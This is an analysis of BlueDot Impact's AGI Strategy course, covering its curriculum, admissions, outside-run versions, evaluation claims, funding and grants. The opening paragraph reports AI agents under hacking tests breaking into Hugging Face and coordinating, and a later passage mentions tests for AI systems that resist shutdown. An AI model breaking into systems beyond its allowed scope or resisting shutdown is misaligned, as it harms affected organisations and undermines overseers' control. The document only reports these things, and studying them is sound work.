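The incident took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, found the machines' communication and selflessness the scariest part, and wrote that he had become more worried about humans losing a conflict with them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so he is not a neutral observer.

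By September, BlueDot Impact had a lesson on responding to the incident. It put the lesson in the first unit, with competition and coordination, rather than in the third with loss of control. This makes sense if the purpose is to discuss what companies and governments should do after such an event. It also gives beginners a real case before they get to the scenarios about the future. Because the event is so recent, investigators may still correct the facts, and BlueDot will have to keep the lesson up to date.

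BlueDot has changed its list of threats more than once. In the podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (Into AI Safety, 2025), Ang, BlueDot's first employee, discussed three threats, which were catastrophic terrorism, the concentration of wealth and power, and weaker human oversight in dangerous situations such as warfare. The four options of early 2026 kept concentrated power, and pandemics covered part of the terrorist threat. The three threats of September are nearly the same as those in The Future of AI, so someone who takes both courses studies them twice, at greater length the second time.

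After the revision, every participant discussed the same threats, which probably makes for a better conversation in a group of eight. But gradual disempowerment and the collapse of infrastructure no longer had their own lessons. These had been the two longest options, at 85 minutes each, and were perhaps the most relevant to someone who runs a company or a water utility.

In the fourth unit, BlueDot replaced the lessons on layers with lessons on strategies. One of these is "pacing", which means controlling the speed of AI development so that safety measures can keep up. The idea was not entirely new to the course, since a treaty would be one way to do this, but participants now compare it directly with the alternatives. They also examine objections and write their own assessment of the situation. How much the objections add depends on which critics participants read. Some think AGI is decades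 away, while others accept that it is close but think a slowdown would do more harm than good.

The course asks people to weigh a case and reach their own conclusion, as a general education course would. But BlueDot kept "Start Contributing" as the last unit, so someone who finds the objections convincing in the fourth unit still goes on to plan a contribution in the fifth.

### Who gets a place

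BlueDot first used the course for people fairly close to the plan's "leaders and entrepreneurs". According to its *Announcing incubator week v2*, in autumn 2025 BlueDot recruited founders of new organisations from among the participants, and had received more than 2,000 applications for AGI Strategy and the technical course combined.

By July 2026, BlueDot Impact had changed its description of the course and now called it "Open to all backgrounds". In November, it told people who were "optimistic and concerned" about AI to "Start here", and promised "a launchpad for your AI safety career". It now designs the course for experts changing direction, people entering the field and ambitious newcomers, rather than for leaders specifically.

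The AGI Strategy course is open to people of all backgrounds, but it does not admit every beginner who applies. Ang (2026) reports in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot rejects more than half of the applications. That is more than twice the share that Cambridge Effective Altruism turned away from its 2022 course for aspiring researchers, although the two groups of applicants are not equivalent, because many more people now apply and some write very little in their applications.

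Ang wants applicants who are "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs, going to events, building things, writing, or talking to people in the field. She has turned down applicants from prestigious institutions who wrote only three words, and accepted people with more modest titles. She finds a plan to "apply for fellowships" too vague, and sees it in dozens of applications every round. She suggests people ask themselves whether they are interested in the most advanced AI in particular, whether they have a specific reason to take the course now, and whether they will act on it fully within six months.

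A schoolteacher could pass this test, and BlueDot has admitted some. But the test favours people who expect their lives to change soon. A judge who only wants to understand the subject in case it comes up in court would have trouble answering the last question. Ang also recommends other training for people who have to comply with the EU's AI Act or set rules for a company's products, and for people interested in bias in hiring software. She suggests that people who haven't thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI start with The Future of AI.

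She also explains why anyone should apply when the materials are free online. The main benefit she names is access to a community of more than 8,000 people, along with grants and individual advice. These are most useful to someone who wants to enter the field. Someone who only wants to learn can read all the materials alone, but misses the discussions.

BlueDot seems to judge the course partly by its best participants. According to a summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the duties in a 2026 vacancy for head of the course included keeping the curriculum "useful for top participants" and advising promising people on jobs, fellowships and grants. The listing also mentioned completion and participants' general experience. The board used AI to write the summary, so the exact wording may not be BlueDot's.

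### Versions run by others

People BlueDot does not admit can still take the course in a group run by someone else. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) allows friends, student societies, workplace groups and others to use and adapt the curriculum, as long as they credit BlueDot and market the course under their own name. They may not issue certificates for completing BlueDot's course. BlueDot asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether there were any "standout participants" it should know about, so a local reading group can become another source of recruits. BlueDot does not usually run courses inside companies or institutions itself, but it makes exceptions where it expects a particularly large effect.

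Khullani Abdullahi, rather than BlueDot, offered the version that comes closest to the "leaders" of the 2025 plan. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* announced a five-week series on Zoom for state and local officials in the United States. Abdullahi restricted it to elected officials, their chiefs of staff and policy advisers, heads of agencies and departments, and people who work on city planning or economic development. The sessions were private and off the record, so officials could admit to not understanding something without it being reported.

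Abdullahi shortened the course by almost a third, replacing three hours of preparation and a two-hour session each week with two hours of reading and videos and a 90-minute session. Each session started with a 20-minute briefing, which left 70 minutes for discussion, compared with 120 in BlueDot's groups. Senior officials are likely to often arrive without having done the reading, so the briefing presumably helped.

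The first four sessions covered the same subjects as BlueDot's early 2026 syllabus and added local questions to each. Officials were to discuss how losing office jobs could reduce state and city tax revenue, and how to protect public systems from cyberattacks that use AI. They were also to look at HB4705, a bill on AI, and to consider the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a minimum requirement for public agencies and their suppliers. Ang had sent people with compliance questions elsewhere, but officials who buy software and write budgets can't avoid those questions.

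The last session changed the most. BlueDot's participants use it to plan how to start contributing to AI safety, while Abdullahi's were to move "from Theory to Legislation", which all of them could do without changing jobs. The government version is therefore a general education course, adapted from a recruitment course by using local examples and changing the final task.

Abdullahi was less careful than BlueDot about what is uncertain. In the announcement, Abdullahi promised to strip away the hype, but described AGI and advanced AI as "no longer distant science fiction" and as "immediate realities". BlueDot treats whether AGI is close as an open question in its second unit. An official who believes the announcement may plan the city's budget around job losses that come much later, or not at all.

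The announcement is evidence of what Abdullahi intended to teach. It doesn't include participant numbers or results, so it can't show whether officials came back each week or whether any of them drafted a law. BlueDot could learn a lot by asking Abdullahi, and its rules invite organisers to get in touch after a course.

Other organisers changed less. EA Geneva, an effective altruism group, spread the five sessions over ten weeks so that people had time for two to three hours of reading before each one. It also offered to teach participants to turn the readings into slides, flashcards and podcasts with an AI tool, and suggested that they might then need only one hour. Participants who did this would be relying on an AI's summary of arguments about how far to trust AI. The organiser of another in-person group copied BlueDot's hours and, according to the *Course Intake Form*, asked applicants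 what they had read about AI safety and which aspect of advanced AI they thought people neglected or misunderstood most. Asking such questions probably leads to a group much like BlueDot's.

### What participants report

Jason Collins recommends the course in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). He had previously written in favour of handing more decisions to AI, because decades of research show that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some areas. Through the weekly discussions he became interested in where this might end if competition between companies and states pushed people out of decisions altogether. He thought this was the risk his background best equipped him to write about, and put together the reading list.

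Collins included the expected texts, including *The Intelligence Curse* and Erwan's summary, but added older research on automation. A 1983 paper points out that when machines do the routine work, the people left to handle emergencies get too little practice. In a 1999 experiment, people who used an imperfect decision aid did worse than people who had none. Collins brought useful knowledge from one field to another without announcing a new career. BlueDot might not count this as a success, since its measures mostly concern jobs. By September, the subject that had interested him no longer had its own lesson.

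A microbiologist who works on science and innovation in Nigeria also wrote about the course after finishing it, praising its emphasis on incentives and institutions and the way it pushed people from ideas towards projects. But much of the discussion of AGI strategy assumed strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. For example, a health service can't look for new diseases in wastewater where there are no sewers.

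To address this problem, the microbiologist planned a solar-powered laboratory that would travel between rural areas, take samples and read the genetic material in them. The course helped to narrow down what had been a vague idea, but nobody in biosecurity had shown any interest in it since. The microbiologist was still unsure how useful the community was, and felt that it favoured certain kinds of people and places. Even so, the microbiologist advised anyone deciding whether to study alone to join a group and exchange ideas, unless they felt the same way about the community.

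This account supports BlueDot's belief that the course helps people turn a concern into a plan, but it casts doubt on the community that Ang presents as the main reason to apply. One participant's disappointment doesn't show how common the experience is, and biosecurity experts may have had good technical reasons to pass over the proposal. BlueDot is aware of the general problem, since Ang discussed elitism and echo chambers in AI safety on the podcast with Jacob Haimes. Haimes was a friendly interviewer, having worked for BlueDot as a facilitator and encouraged listeners to apply for jobs there.

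BlueDot did not admit Dillan to the group he had applied for. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, he describes a non-technical background, "mostly working with people", and a wish to become a facilitator in AI safety. After the rejection, he organised two online reading groups, which were to cover one unit a day from 31 August to 4 September 2026. He had already hosted a day of an AI safety hackathon in London. On paper, these activities match what Ang looks for in applicants.

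BlueDot may have had too few places, or Dillan may have written a weak application, so his case doesn't prove that BlueDot chose badly. His groups met for one hour per unit, half as long as BlueDot's, and had no BlueDot facilitators. Comparing the two would have been an easy way to find out how much the extra hour and the facilitators matter. Dillan's members and a BlueDot group could each have written an assessment of the situation at the end of the fourth unit, and a reader who didn't know which group each came from could have compared how well they understood the arguments.

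## Does a recruitment course work as general education?

Abdullahi and Dillan both used BlueDot's syllabus but left out its admissions process and its help with finding jobs. BlueDot designed those parts, along with the small groups and the final plan for contributing to AI safety, for people who might join the field. A nurse or a town planner who wants to understand AI without changing careers may find some of these parts useful and others a nuisance.

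The table compares the courses. Its hours for 2022 are estimated from the 2023 round, when BlueDot asked for about four hours a week over 12 weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

| Course | Admission | Hours | Live groups | Final task | Published measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 2022 | Application, 76% offered a place | About 48 | Four to six people | A project | Share working on AI safety two years later |
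| Governance, 2024 | Application | At least 40, plus a project | Small groups | A project | Testimonials and names of employers |
| Five-day introduction and economics course, 2024–25 | Application (economists only for the economics course) | About 15 for five days, 45 for nine weeks | About six people | Choosing how to contribute, or a research project | None |
| The Future of AI, since 2025 | Open to anyone | 1.5 | None | An action plan | Number of graduates |
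| AGI Strategy, 2026 | Application, more than half rejected | 25 | About eight people | A plan to contribute | Share of graduates in "impactful roles", for all courses together |

Every course ends with learners making or planning a contribution to AI safety. The 2024 governance course gave certificates only to people who submitted a project, which BlueDot pointed out they could discuss in later applications, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*. The technical course has used the same action plan template as AGI Strategy, and BlueDot Impact's *Start contributing* lists the template alongside optional guides to careers in alignment. Even people who spend only 90 minutes on The Future of AI must complete an exercise headed "Your AI Safety Action Plan" to get a certificate, according to BlueDot Impact's *How can I help make AI go well?*

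The courses differ most in length and in how much BlueDot knows about their outcomes. The 2022 course took about 32 times as long as The Future of AI, and it is the only one with a published BlueDot analysis of what participants did afterward.

### What general learners could gain

Small groups with a facilitator are probably as useful to a lawyer as to a future researcher. Many participants in the June 2024 alignment course valued the discussions for helping them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading, according to Jones's summary of their feedback. Of these benefits, only meeting people has much to do with finding a job. The usefulness of discussion also fits the MIT physics study, in which students learned more from classes built around it than from an open online course.

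Two-thirds of BlueDot's participants were still attending in the eighth week, whereas only about one in eight people finishes a typical open course. The groups can't explain the whole difference, because attendance and completion are different measures and BlueDot had selected its participants. Groups also made scheduling harder. As people dropped out, BlueDot disbanded the smallest groups, and some members had to change their regular meeting time, which is more difficult for someone who works shifts.

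Much of the content suits both audiences too. A lawyer and a researcher both need to know how companies train language models and why a model may not behave as its developers intended. Jones thought participants picked up this kind of knowledge very well, but rated the course only "okay, but not excellent" at developing motivation and skills. This weakness matters much more to a recruiter than to a general educator, because people who understand a problem but don't feel moved to work on it won't apply for jobs.

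However, Jones said participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. He counted this as a problem of motivation, but it is also a gap in understanding of the subject BlueDot considers most important. Some facilitators said the course was not clear enough about such risks, and one thought the techniques it taught did not help people see how to solve the underlying problems. A general audience would probably have at least as much trouble.

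BlueDot tried to teach critical thinking, clear writing, and how to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Jones acknowledged that these skills were not specific to alignment, but hiring managers had told BlueDot that many people trying to enter the field lacked them. Critical thinking and writing are useful in almost any job, so teaching them better would help both aspiring researchers and general professionals.

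Open entry can also bring in people whom a stricter course would turn away. David Conrad, an Australian entrepreneur with no technical background, ran a nationwide chain of luxury pet resorts before burnout and the pandemic led him to look for something else. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs More Generalists*, early mentors, courses and community helped him get started in AI policy, although the episode description doesn't name the courses. He later helped build Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe and has placed fellows in think tanks and EU institutions.

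Milos Borenovic, an engineer, was chief executive of the financial software company TradeCore until 2023. In BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he tells Dewi Erwan that he took the alignment and governance courses in 2024 and regards them as his way into AI safety. He particularly valued the discussions and having to produce something for the project. He then tried working alone on a blog and a website about AI risks. Partly through BlueDot, he met someone who introduced him to Mike McCormick of Halcyon Futures, and McCormick introduced him to Lucid Computing. Borenovic is now its chief product officer and works on ways to verify which AI models are running on the chips in a data centre.

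Borenovic left TradeCore before he took the courses, partly because he had already decided to devote himself to AI safety. Like the 85 people in the 2022 analysis who already had plans, he got contacts and a faster start rather than a new direction. He also has a PhD in electrical engineering and was building neural networks in 2005, so a stricter admissions process would probably have accepted him. Conrad is the better example of an unexpected recruit. Both men left their old careers, so their stories support admitting more kinds of people to a recruitment course but don't show that the courses work for people who stay in their careers.

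BlueDot also chose both stories for its podcast. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, another career changer describes treating paid work as a side project for six months while trying to enter the field. This person had finished BlueDot's short course, applied for AGI Strategy and found promising leads, but had no confirmed work. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a year of applying for roles after a government placement without getting an interview.

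BlueDot sees a shortage of such people. It wrote in the announcement of its online event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants while other vacancies often attract only a few. Both accounts could be true if, as BlueDot adds, employers expect a lot and the route into these jobs is largely informal. A general learner who takes the advice to switch careers could still lose a year.

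### Where the design gets in the way

Ang warns that AGI Strategy is not for "passive learners", and she uses each application to judge how the person will behave in a discussion. If three people in a group of eight haven't done the reading, the other five have a worse conversation, and a general course with live groups would have the same problem. That is a good reason to select people who will study, but for some groups BlueDot could do this without Ang's question about acting on the course within six months.

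The time commitment is harder to overcome. BlueDot Impact says its governance course takes six to seven hours a week for six weeks, or six to seven hours a day for six days. Few parents with full-time jobs have that much free time. Jones also reported that BlueDot often underestimated how long technical reading takes, and the newcomers a general course is meant for are likely to read most slowly.

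The course is free, but it takes a working person 25 to 40 hours of their own time. BlueDot can fairly reply that nobody learns this subject in an evening, and that it already offers two speeds and groups in many time zones. Abdullahi's version for officials took 17.5 hours, though, which suggests that an organiser who knows the audience can shorten the course. Employers could help more than BlueDot can, by giving staff a week off to take it.

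The final unit is easier to change. Advice in this field often treats staying in a job as second best. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* advises people who can't change career now to donate, spread clear thinking about AI, or prepare to switch later. It doesn't suggest doing their present job differently. BlueDot's plan can cover any kind of contribution, though, and someone who has to write down a next step is more likely to take one. BlueDot could keep the exercise and ask people who are staying in their jobs what they will do differently at work next month. Abdullahi made much the same change by ending with legislation.

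BlueDot doesn't report how many graduates stay in their jobs and act differently. It can argue that it exists to enlarge the field's workforce, and that better decisions, unlike new jobs, usually don't appear on LinkedIn. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers do more good, counts more than job changes. It estimated that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career changes and about 70 new pledges to give to effective charities, so an accountant who keeps her job and gives away part of her salary counts as a success. Better judgement on the job would be harder to measure than signed pledges.

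### Four levels of evaluation

In 1959, Donald Kirkpatrick of the University of Wisconsin proposed a way to evaluate training that many employers still use. He distinguished four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The table applies them to BlueDot's courses.

| Level | What an evaluator asks | BlueDot's published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants like the training and find it relevant? | Ratings and written feedback |
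| Learning | What do they know, or what can they do, that they couldn't before? | Self-graded exercises, interviews and projects |
| Behaviour | What do they do differently at work? | Career changes and a few individual stories |
| Results | What did the change achieve for the employer or the public? | A few examples, such as alumni who helped write Anthropic's safety policies |

BlueDot has the most evidence on reaction. On the June 2024 alignment course, participants rated the readings above 4 on average in every session except the second, which introduced alignment. Such ratings help a teacher decide what to rewrite, but they are a poor guide to the other levels. In 1997, Alliger and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that how much people enjoyed their training was almost unrelated to their later performance at work. Ratings of how useful the training seemed were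 slightly better predictors.

The evidence on learning is reasonable but incomplete. Jones reported that most of the participants BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Half of all participants submitted a project, and BlueDot rated 56% of those projects as high-quality, so 28% of the class produced high-quality work, up from 15% in the previous round. But BlueDot published no test of what people knew at the start, so some of the best projects may have come from people who could have written them three months earlier. A short quiz before the first session and again after the last would help separate what participants learned from what they already knew.

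Career changes belong under behaviour in Kirkpatrick's scheme, but they fit it awkwardly. Kirkpatrick had in mind employers training their own staff, who would see a worker taking the course and then resigning as a loss, whereas BlueDot sees it as a success. Changing jobs is also only one kind of behaviour. Most people who take a course on AI will never change jobs because of it, and BlueDot has only individual stories about what those people do.

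Jones wrote that BlueDot would ideally measure whether graduates were having more positive impact on the world's most important problems, but that this was very difficult, partly because many need further training before they have much effect. BlueDot therefore aimed for more accepted participants, higher ratings, better attendance, better understanding, and more and better projects. These goals are sensible for improving a course, but they concern reaction and learning, and a course could meet all of them without any participant doing anything differently at work.

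### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot's most prominent evidence is the 25% figure on its homepage. BlueDot does not define "impactful roles" or give the dates, the number of graduates, or the share of them it reached. Its course pages do not give these details either.

Each missing detail could change the figure greatly. Suppose 1,000 people start a course and 700 finish it. Six months later, 280 of them answer a survey, and 70 of those have an impactful role. The table shows three ways to report this result, assuming nobody else found such a role.

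| Share of | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who answered the survey | 280 | 25% |
| All graduates | 700 | 10% |
| Everyone who started | 1,000 | 7% |

The true share could also be 25% of all graduates, if those who didn't reply did just as well. An "impactful role" could mean a permanent job on a safety team, a three-month fellowship, or a promotion the person already expected.

BlueDot's other numbers suggest that the 25% doesn't apply to all its alumni. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be most of the "few thousand people" the same homepage describes as working to make AI go well. In the spring of 2026, BlueDot wrote that "100s" of its 7,000 alumni were doing such work, which, taken literally, is less than 15%. The 2025 plan implied 20%. The 25% may cover only recent courses, or it may include jobs that BlueDot leaves out when it counts the field.

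The job-change figure of a quarter probably excludes people who took only The Future of AI, since a 90-minute course is unlikely to lead that many of them to change jobs. The alumni total is more likely to include them, judging by a count from April 2026, when BlueDot told people finishing that course that it had 3,245 graduates. Adding these to the 7,000 alumni BlueDot claimed that month gives 10,245, close to the total it gave in June. If BlueDot did combine them, the two numbers on its homepage cover different groups, and multiplying them does not give a valid count of people who changed jobs.

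Other training organisations publish more. Generation, which trains people for jobs in 17 countries, reports the share of its graduates in work 90 and 180 days after they finish. It used to count only those it had just reached. According to Generation's *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit*, people without work are somewhat less likely to reply, so it now uses each graduate's last known status and leaves out only those it has never reached. This change lowered the 180-day rate from about 81% to 77%. Generation had replies from at least 93% of graduates in their first year. If BlueDot had replies from a much smaller share, its true rate could be much further from the published one.

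Good follow-up can be inexpensive. Generation spends less than 1% of its cost per learner on it. The same share of the cost of BlueDot's five-day course would be less than £6 a person. In one country, Generation raised the response rate to its two-year survey from 30% to 70% by using WhatsApp, shortening the survey and phoning people who hadn't answered.

Publishing a survey's response rate is useful even when the rate is low, because readers can then calculate the range in which the true figure lies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46% of alumni from the first four rounds of the MATS fellowship, or 72 people, answered a survey, and that 78% of them were working on alignment or the control of AI systems. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share was therefore between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, and about 90%, if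 all of them did. This range is wide, but readers can't calculate one at all for BlueDot's figure.

High Impact Professionals also removed a few career changes from its earlier totals because they never happened. BlueDot may make similar corrections, but it hasn't published any. To make the 25% credible, it would need to publish how many people finished cohort courses in a given period, how many of them it reached, and how many of those had started a paid AI safety job since applying.

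### From the course to the job

Researchers who study workplace training use the word "transfer" for people applying at work what they have learned. The popular claim that only 10% of spending on training leads to transfer goes back to a 1982 article by Georgenson, who had no data to support it. Better research doesn't produce a single percentage, because transfer varies so much from case to case.

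Baldwin and Ford, in a widely used review from 1988, argued that transfer, the use of training on the job, depends on the trainee, the design of the training and the workplace. In 2010, Blume and colleagues combined 89 studies and found more transfer among conscientious and motivated people, and where managers and coworkers supported it. Motivation and support mattered more for skills that require judgement, such as leadership, than for fixed procedures, and much of what a course on AI strategy teaches is judgement. They also found that these relationships looked stronger when the same people reported both their circumstances and their use of the training, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of alumni.

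In 2005, Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan reviewed 117 studies of a more specific method, in which trainees watch someone do a task well and then practise it. The training had its largest effects on what people learned, smaller effects on what they did at work, and the smallest on results for the organisation. Trainees used more of what they learned when they set goals, practised on situations they made up themselves, and had managers who also took the training.

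This research lends some support to selecting motivated applicants and ending the course with a plan, the two parts of BlueDot's design that seem least suited to general learners. Both should increase transfer, but they help most when the motivation and the plan concern work that the person will actually do. An official who writes a plan for a career she never enters still has no plan for her current job.

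BlueDot's courses lack workplace support. Participants mostly join alone and are grouped with strangers, and their managers may not know they are taking the course. Abdullahi's series was open to elected officials, their chiefs of staff and their policy advisers, so a mayor and her adviser could have attended together. Colleagues could also take BlueDot's course together if their office ran it under BlueDot's rules. But most research on transfer concerns skills that employers wanted their staff to use, so it may apply less well to a subject that a manager considers far-fetched.

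### A civil servant who keeps her job

Suppose a civil servant manages software contracts at the ministry that pays unemployment benefits. Her department expects suppliers to offer systems built on large language models, and she wants to know what could go wrong, so she takes the governance course in the evenings. A classmate already follows AI policy closely and is about to apply for a job at a think tank, which he gets four months later. The table gives invented results for both.

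| | Civil servant | Classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Test before and after the course, out of 20 | 8 and 15 | 15 and 16 |
| Contracts that require independent testing, before and after | 1 in 10, then 7 in 10 | Not applicable |
| Job six months later | The same | Policy researcher |
| Score on a recruitment measure | 0 | 1 |
| Score on an education measure | High | Low |

She learned far more than he did and changed how a ministry buys software, but she wouldn't count in a measure of new jobs. If two people in a group of eight move into the field, the group matches BlueDot's 25%, whatever the other six learned. The six-month limit can also affect the result. If she transferred to the ministry's new AI team in the fifth month, she might count as a success, but she wouldn't if she transferred in the seventh. BlueDot could also regard her present job as impactful and might then count her without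 a job change, but it hasn't published a rule.

The education measure has weaknesses too. The ministry may have told all its staff to demand independent testing that year, so an evaluator should compare her contracts with those of colleagues who didn't take the course. More testing can also do harm, if it delays a reliable system for six months and people wait longer for their benefits. The evaluator would also need to look at results, such as how many faults the testers found before the software went into use and how long the tests took.

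These checks would take more work than looking someone up on LinkedIn. BlueDot could start by asking every graduate for one example of something they did differently at work, then ask a sample of their colleagues to confirm it. If it had done this for its 2024 courses, it might now be able to tell donors how many decision-makers had changed a decision.

It would still have to decide how much her example counts. Her classmate might spend 1,800 hours a year on AI policy, while she spends perhaps 50, so by hours alone 36 officials like her would match him. But she controls contracts directly, while he can only make recommendations. She could easily have more effect than he does if other ministries copied her testing clause, but probably not otherwise.

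BlueDot's grants favour the classmate's route, offering $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field. The civil servant would not qualify while she stays at the ministry, but she could apply for up to $20,000 to run a project or host an event, for example to teach other contract managers what she had learned.

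## What the broadening shows about field-building priorities

BlueDot invites teachers, lawyers and diplomats to apply, but its funding and spending are better evidence of what it wants from them. Its largest known donor pays it to build a workforce, and BlueDot has spent more on grants for 84 people changing careers than on any other type of grant.

### Who pays BlueDot

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended five publicly disclosed grants to BlueDot. Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, keeps records of them. The first grant dates from June 2022 (Good Ventures, *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*), and a larger one followed a month after the second (Good Ventures, *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)*). The table lists all five with their recorded purpose or focus area.

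| Date | Amount | Purpose or focus area |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | "Growing and empowering the EA community" (EA is effective altruism) |
| June 2023 | $388,890 | Growing the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| July 2023 | $1,542,364 | The same |
| August 2024 | $2,468,511 over two years, reduced from about $4.98 million | Capacity building for global catastrophic risks |
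| 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | The same, with BlueDot's mission described as building a workforce |

In 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy described BlueDot's courses as helping people increase the impact of their careers, which could include helping a civil servant do her present job better. The description in Good Ventures' record of the 2025 grant, "the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI", fits that case less well. Public understanding does not appear in any of the five records.

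The 2025 grant is worth about $8.5 million a year, seven times as much as the revised 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy may have halved the 2024 grant because it already had the larger one in mind, though the records include no explanation for the change.

The five grants add up to $32.1 million, or 45% of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised. In late 2025 BlueDot put its total at $34 million, which matches the sum of the grants if the 2024 one is counted at Open Philanthropy's original figure, so it probably had no other large donor until then. It has raised about $37 million since, more than in its first three years, and its website names no donors next to the total. The new money could be another grant from Coefficient Giving or a gift from a new donor. The source matters because BlueDot teaches people about AI companies and helps those companies hire, and it hasn't said whether any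 of the money came from AI companies or their staff.

### What BlueDot pays for

BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants of its own. The totals in the table come from BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Type of grant | Total | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career transition | $5.3 million | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Rapid | $4.3 million | 1,359 | about $3,200 |
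| Seed (new projects and organisations) | $1.5 million | 19 | about $79,000 |
| Media | $803,000 | 11 | about $73,000 |

These add up to $11.9 million, and BlueDot doesn't explain the other $0.7 million, which may be older grants. Career transitions account for 6% of the grants and 45% of the money.

The terms in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* suit people who have already decided to change careers. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job, must report every week, and must return any unspent money if they find a full-time role. Applicants have to explain how their work could reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI or biological threats, and show that they have already started the transition. They don't have to prove that they couldn't change careers without the grant, but BlueDot asks what difference the money would make. BlueDot could not answer that counterfactual question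 for its 2022 course, and applicants seeking $63,000 have a strong incentive to overstate the difference.

BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people. Coefficient Giving has been more flexible with its career grants. It paid for a master's degree for Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to move into AI safety research after taking a BlueDot course.

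At the $500 to $1,000 per student that BlueDot quoted to donors in 2024, the $5.3 million would have paid for 5,300 to 10,600 people to take a course. BlueDot estimates that its 2022 course redirected about 6% of students into AI safety. At that rate, the courses would have redirected 310 to 620 people, several times the 84 that BlueDot paid to move. The 2022 students were unusually keen, so the rate would probably fall with this many students. BlueDot may also have had money for more courses but too few applicants it wanted. Or it may think that one experienced person is worth more than several beginners, which would fit its other recent choices.

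Of BlueDot's spending, the rapid grants best serve people who keep their jobs. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, only current participants and facilitators could apply at first, and BlueDot normally did not pay for their time. When it published *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* earlier in 2026, it had raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and hoped to triple that total. By November the total was $4.3 million. Anyone can now apply for up to $20,000, including living costs, without having taken a course.

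BlueDot's staff list suggests the same priorities as its career grants. Of the 20 positions on its website, seven are in courses, nine are in grants, in-person programmes or "talent investing", and four are in leadership and operations. No job title mentions the public course, though the head of courses may look after it.

In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact aimed to teach millions of people about AI safety, find high-impact jobs for 1,000 and raise $30 million. It raised $25 million. By April 2026 The Future of AI had 3,245 graduates, several hundred times fewer than "millions", unless BlueDot meant people who watched a video or read an article. Since then it has put its new money elsewhere, hiring people to make grants and find talent. The small number of staff on the public course doesn't prove that BlueDot considers it worthless, because a course costs little to keep online.

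### Founders with a record

BlueDot launched the AGI Strategy course in 2025 together with a $1 million fund. Within two months the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier companies, and about $50 million in total. BlueDot invited a handful to spend a week in person developing ideas for AI safety organisations. Its first $130,000 in grants went to a tool for pricing AI risks in insurance and to better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

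This suited founders who already had an idea. For problems nobody had come forward to solve, BlueDot tried what it called a startup studio, in which staff would choose a problem, study it, and then look for an experienced entrepreneur to take it on. They started with masks for a pandemic and interviewed more than 50 experts in three weeks.

BlueDot's argument for masks supposes that an attacker releases ten deadly viruses at once, each as contagious as COVID-19. A lockdown would hold only if people at home still had food, water and power, and the workers who supply them would refuse to go to work if they expected to infect their families. BlueDot estimated that the United States had enough disposable masks to protect its healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for other essential workers. Reusable rubber respirators protect better, and they cost less over several months because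 their filters last six months to a year. A stockpile for North America might cost $1 billion to $20 billion, and BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time.

The ideal recruit for this project has run factories or sold equipment to governments, and might never have read about AI. BlueDot said it was looking for serial entrepreneurs "rather than junior talent", because past success is the best predictor of future success. For its 2022 course, BlueDot had brought in young people who wanted to do research and then waited to see where they ended up.

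In-person founding weeks have since become a regular programme. According to BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, 50 people have taken part and raised more than $10 million from outside funders. Their projects include tests for AI systems that resist shutdown and ways to detect undeclared computing power, which a treaty would need. Applicants come with a friend or colleague, must be ready to leave their jobs if the week goes well, and can receive up to $200,000 within two weeks. BlueDot pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a successful applicant. Some of the $10 million may not be due to the programme, since founders who had already raised $50 million would probably have found money for their next project without BlueDot's help.

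After the first week of its incubator, BlueDot reported in *A BlueDot incubator v1* that varied backgrounds had produced diverse perspectives but made it harder to work out the details of a plan. It decided to divide later rounds into policy, research and business. Disagreement between a lawyer and a biologist can help a class discuss a reading, but two people founding a company need to agree on what to build.

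Other organisations have also turned towards founders. On BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued for more founders. Coefficient Giving started Project Tailwind to find founders for AI safety problems "that no one owns". MATS, known for training researchers, added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. According to MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, applicants to one part of the track need either a strong record of running AI safety programmes or impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion.

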